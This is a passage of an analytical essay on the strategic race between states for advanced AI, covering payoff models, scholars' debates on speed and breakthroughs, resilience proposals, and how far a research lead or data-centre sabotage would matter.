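They then change two of these numbers. They lower the score from 2 to 1 when both race, because haste leaves less time for safety research, legislation and diplomacy, and increases the risk of nuclear war. They lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain lasting dominance. Lasting dominance might require a lead of many generations of models, and a rival could steal the leader's models or sabotage its work.

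They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on these scores it is never worse than holding back. Racing scores the same 3 if the other side holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side races. Their argument also depends on a country's restraint making its rival less likely to race. If it does, the situation resembles the stag hunt, in which talks and reassurance can help. They argued in 2025 that no real race had begun, since governments were investing fairly little and many leading models were public, and that American talk of a race could create one.

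Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether slower AI development would make the world safer. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to superintelligence, so fast and open progress might be more stable. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks speed makes companies and countries neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which intense competition usually discourages, so Brundage's is the better guide to a race between rivals.

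Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object to the premise of the race and argue that planning around a sudden breakthrough is a mistake. Their view fits the evidence that countries gain from a general-purpose technology mainly by learning to use it. A government that expected one invention to decide the race might neglect the slower work of adopting the AI it already has. But a government can prepare for a breakthrough without counting on one, and doing so can be sensible even if the odds are fairly low.

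Other proposals would reduce the damage from a breakthrough. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the United States more resilient and better able to counter an adversary's new weapons, whoever leads the race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance rather than with threats of preventive war. A country that could survive coming second would have less to lose by waiting, and it could start preparing without anyone else's agreement.

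### What a lead in AI research would be worth

The case for acting early depends on AI speeding up its own development. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most of the leading AI companies are planning for AI to take over their research, and they quote Sam Altman on doing a decade's work in a year or a month. In 2025 Brundage forecast that by 2027 AI would be capable of most economically valuable tasks that people do on computers. These plans and forecasts don't show that AI could speed up its own development, but a rival government might act before knowing whether it could.

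There are also reasons to expect slower progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, which would make extending a lead harder than catching up. They acknowledge that better algorithms might avoid this problem. But a large part of research is choosing what to study, the kind of open-ended task on which Kapoor and colleagues think AI lags.

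The value of a lead depends on how much the leader's research speeds up. The best open-weight Chinese model trails the best closed models by about 93 days. If the leader's research alone ran at twice the normal speed, the leader would make about six months of ordinary progress in that time. At ten times the normal speed, it would make about two and a half years of progress. A doubling would therefore make a small lead more valuable without producing the sudden leap that MAIM is meant to prevent.

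Attacks on data centres would also become less effective over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers surpass today's most advanced AI without huge data centres. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, training that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 2,800 in two years. MAIM might therefore delay AI development, but it couldn't do so indefinitely.

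A state that made a leap in AI software would still have to turn it into a military advantage. Rivals could watch it build new sensors and interceptors, so the advances most likely to frighten them at short notice are in cyberattacks and the analysis of existing satellite data.
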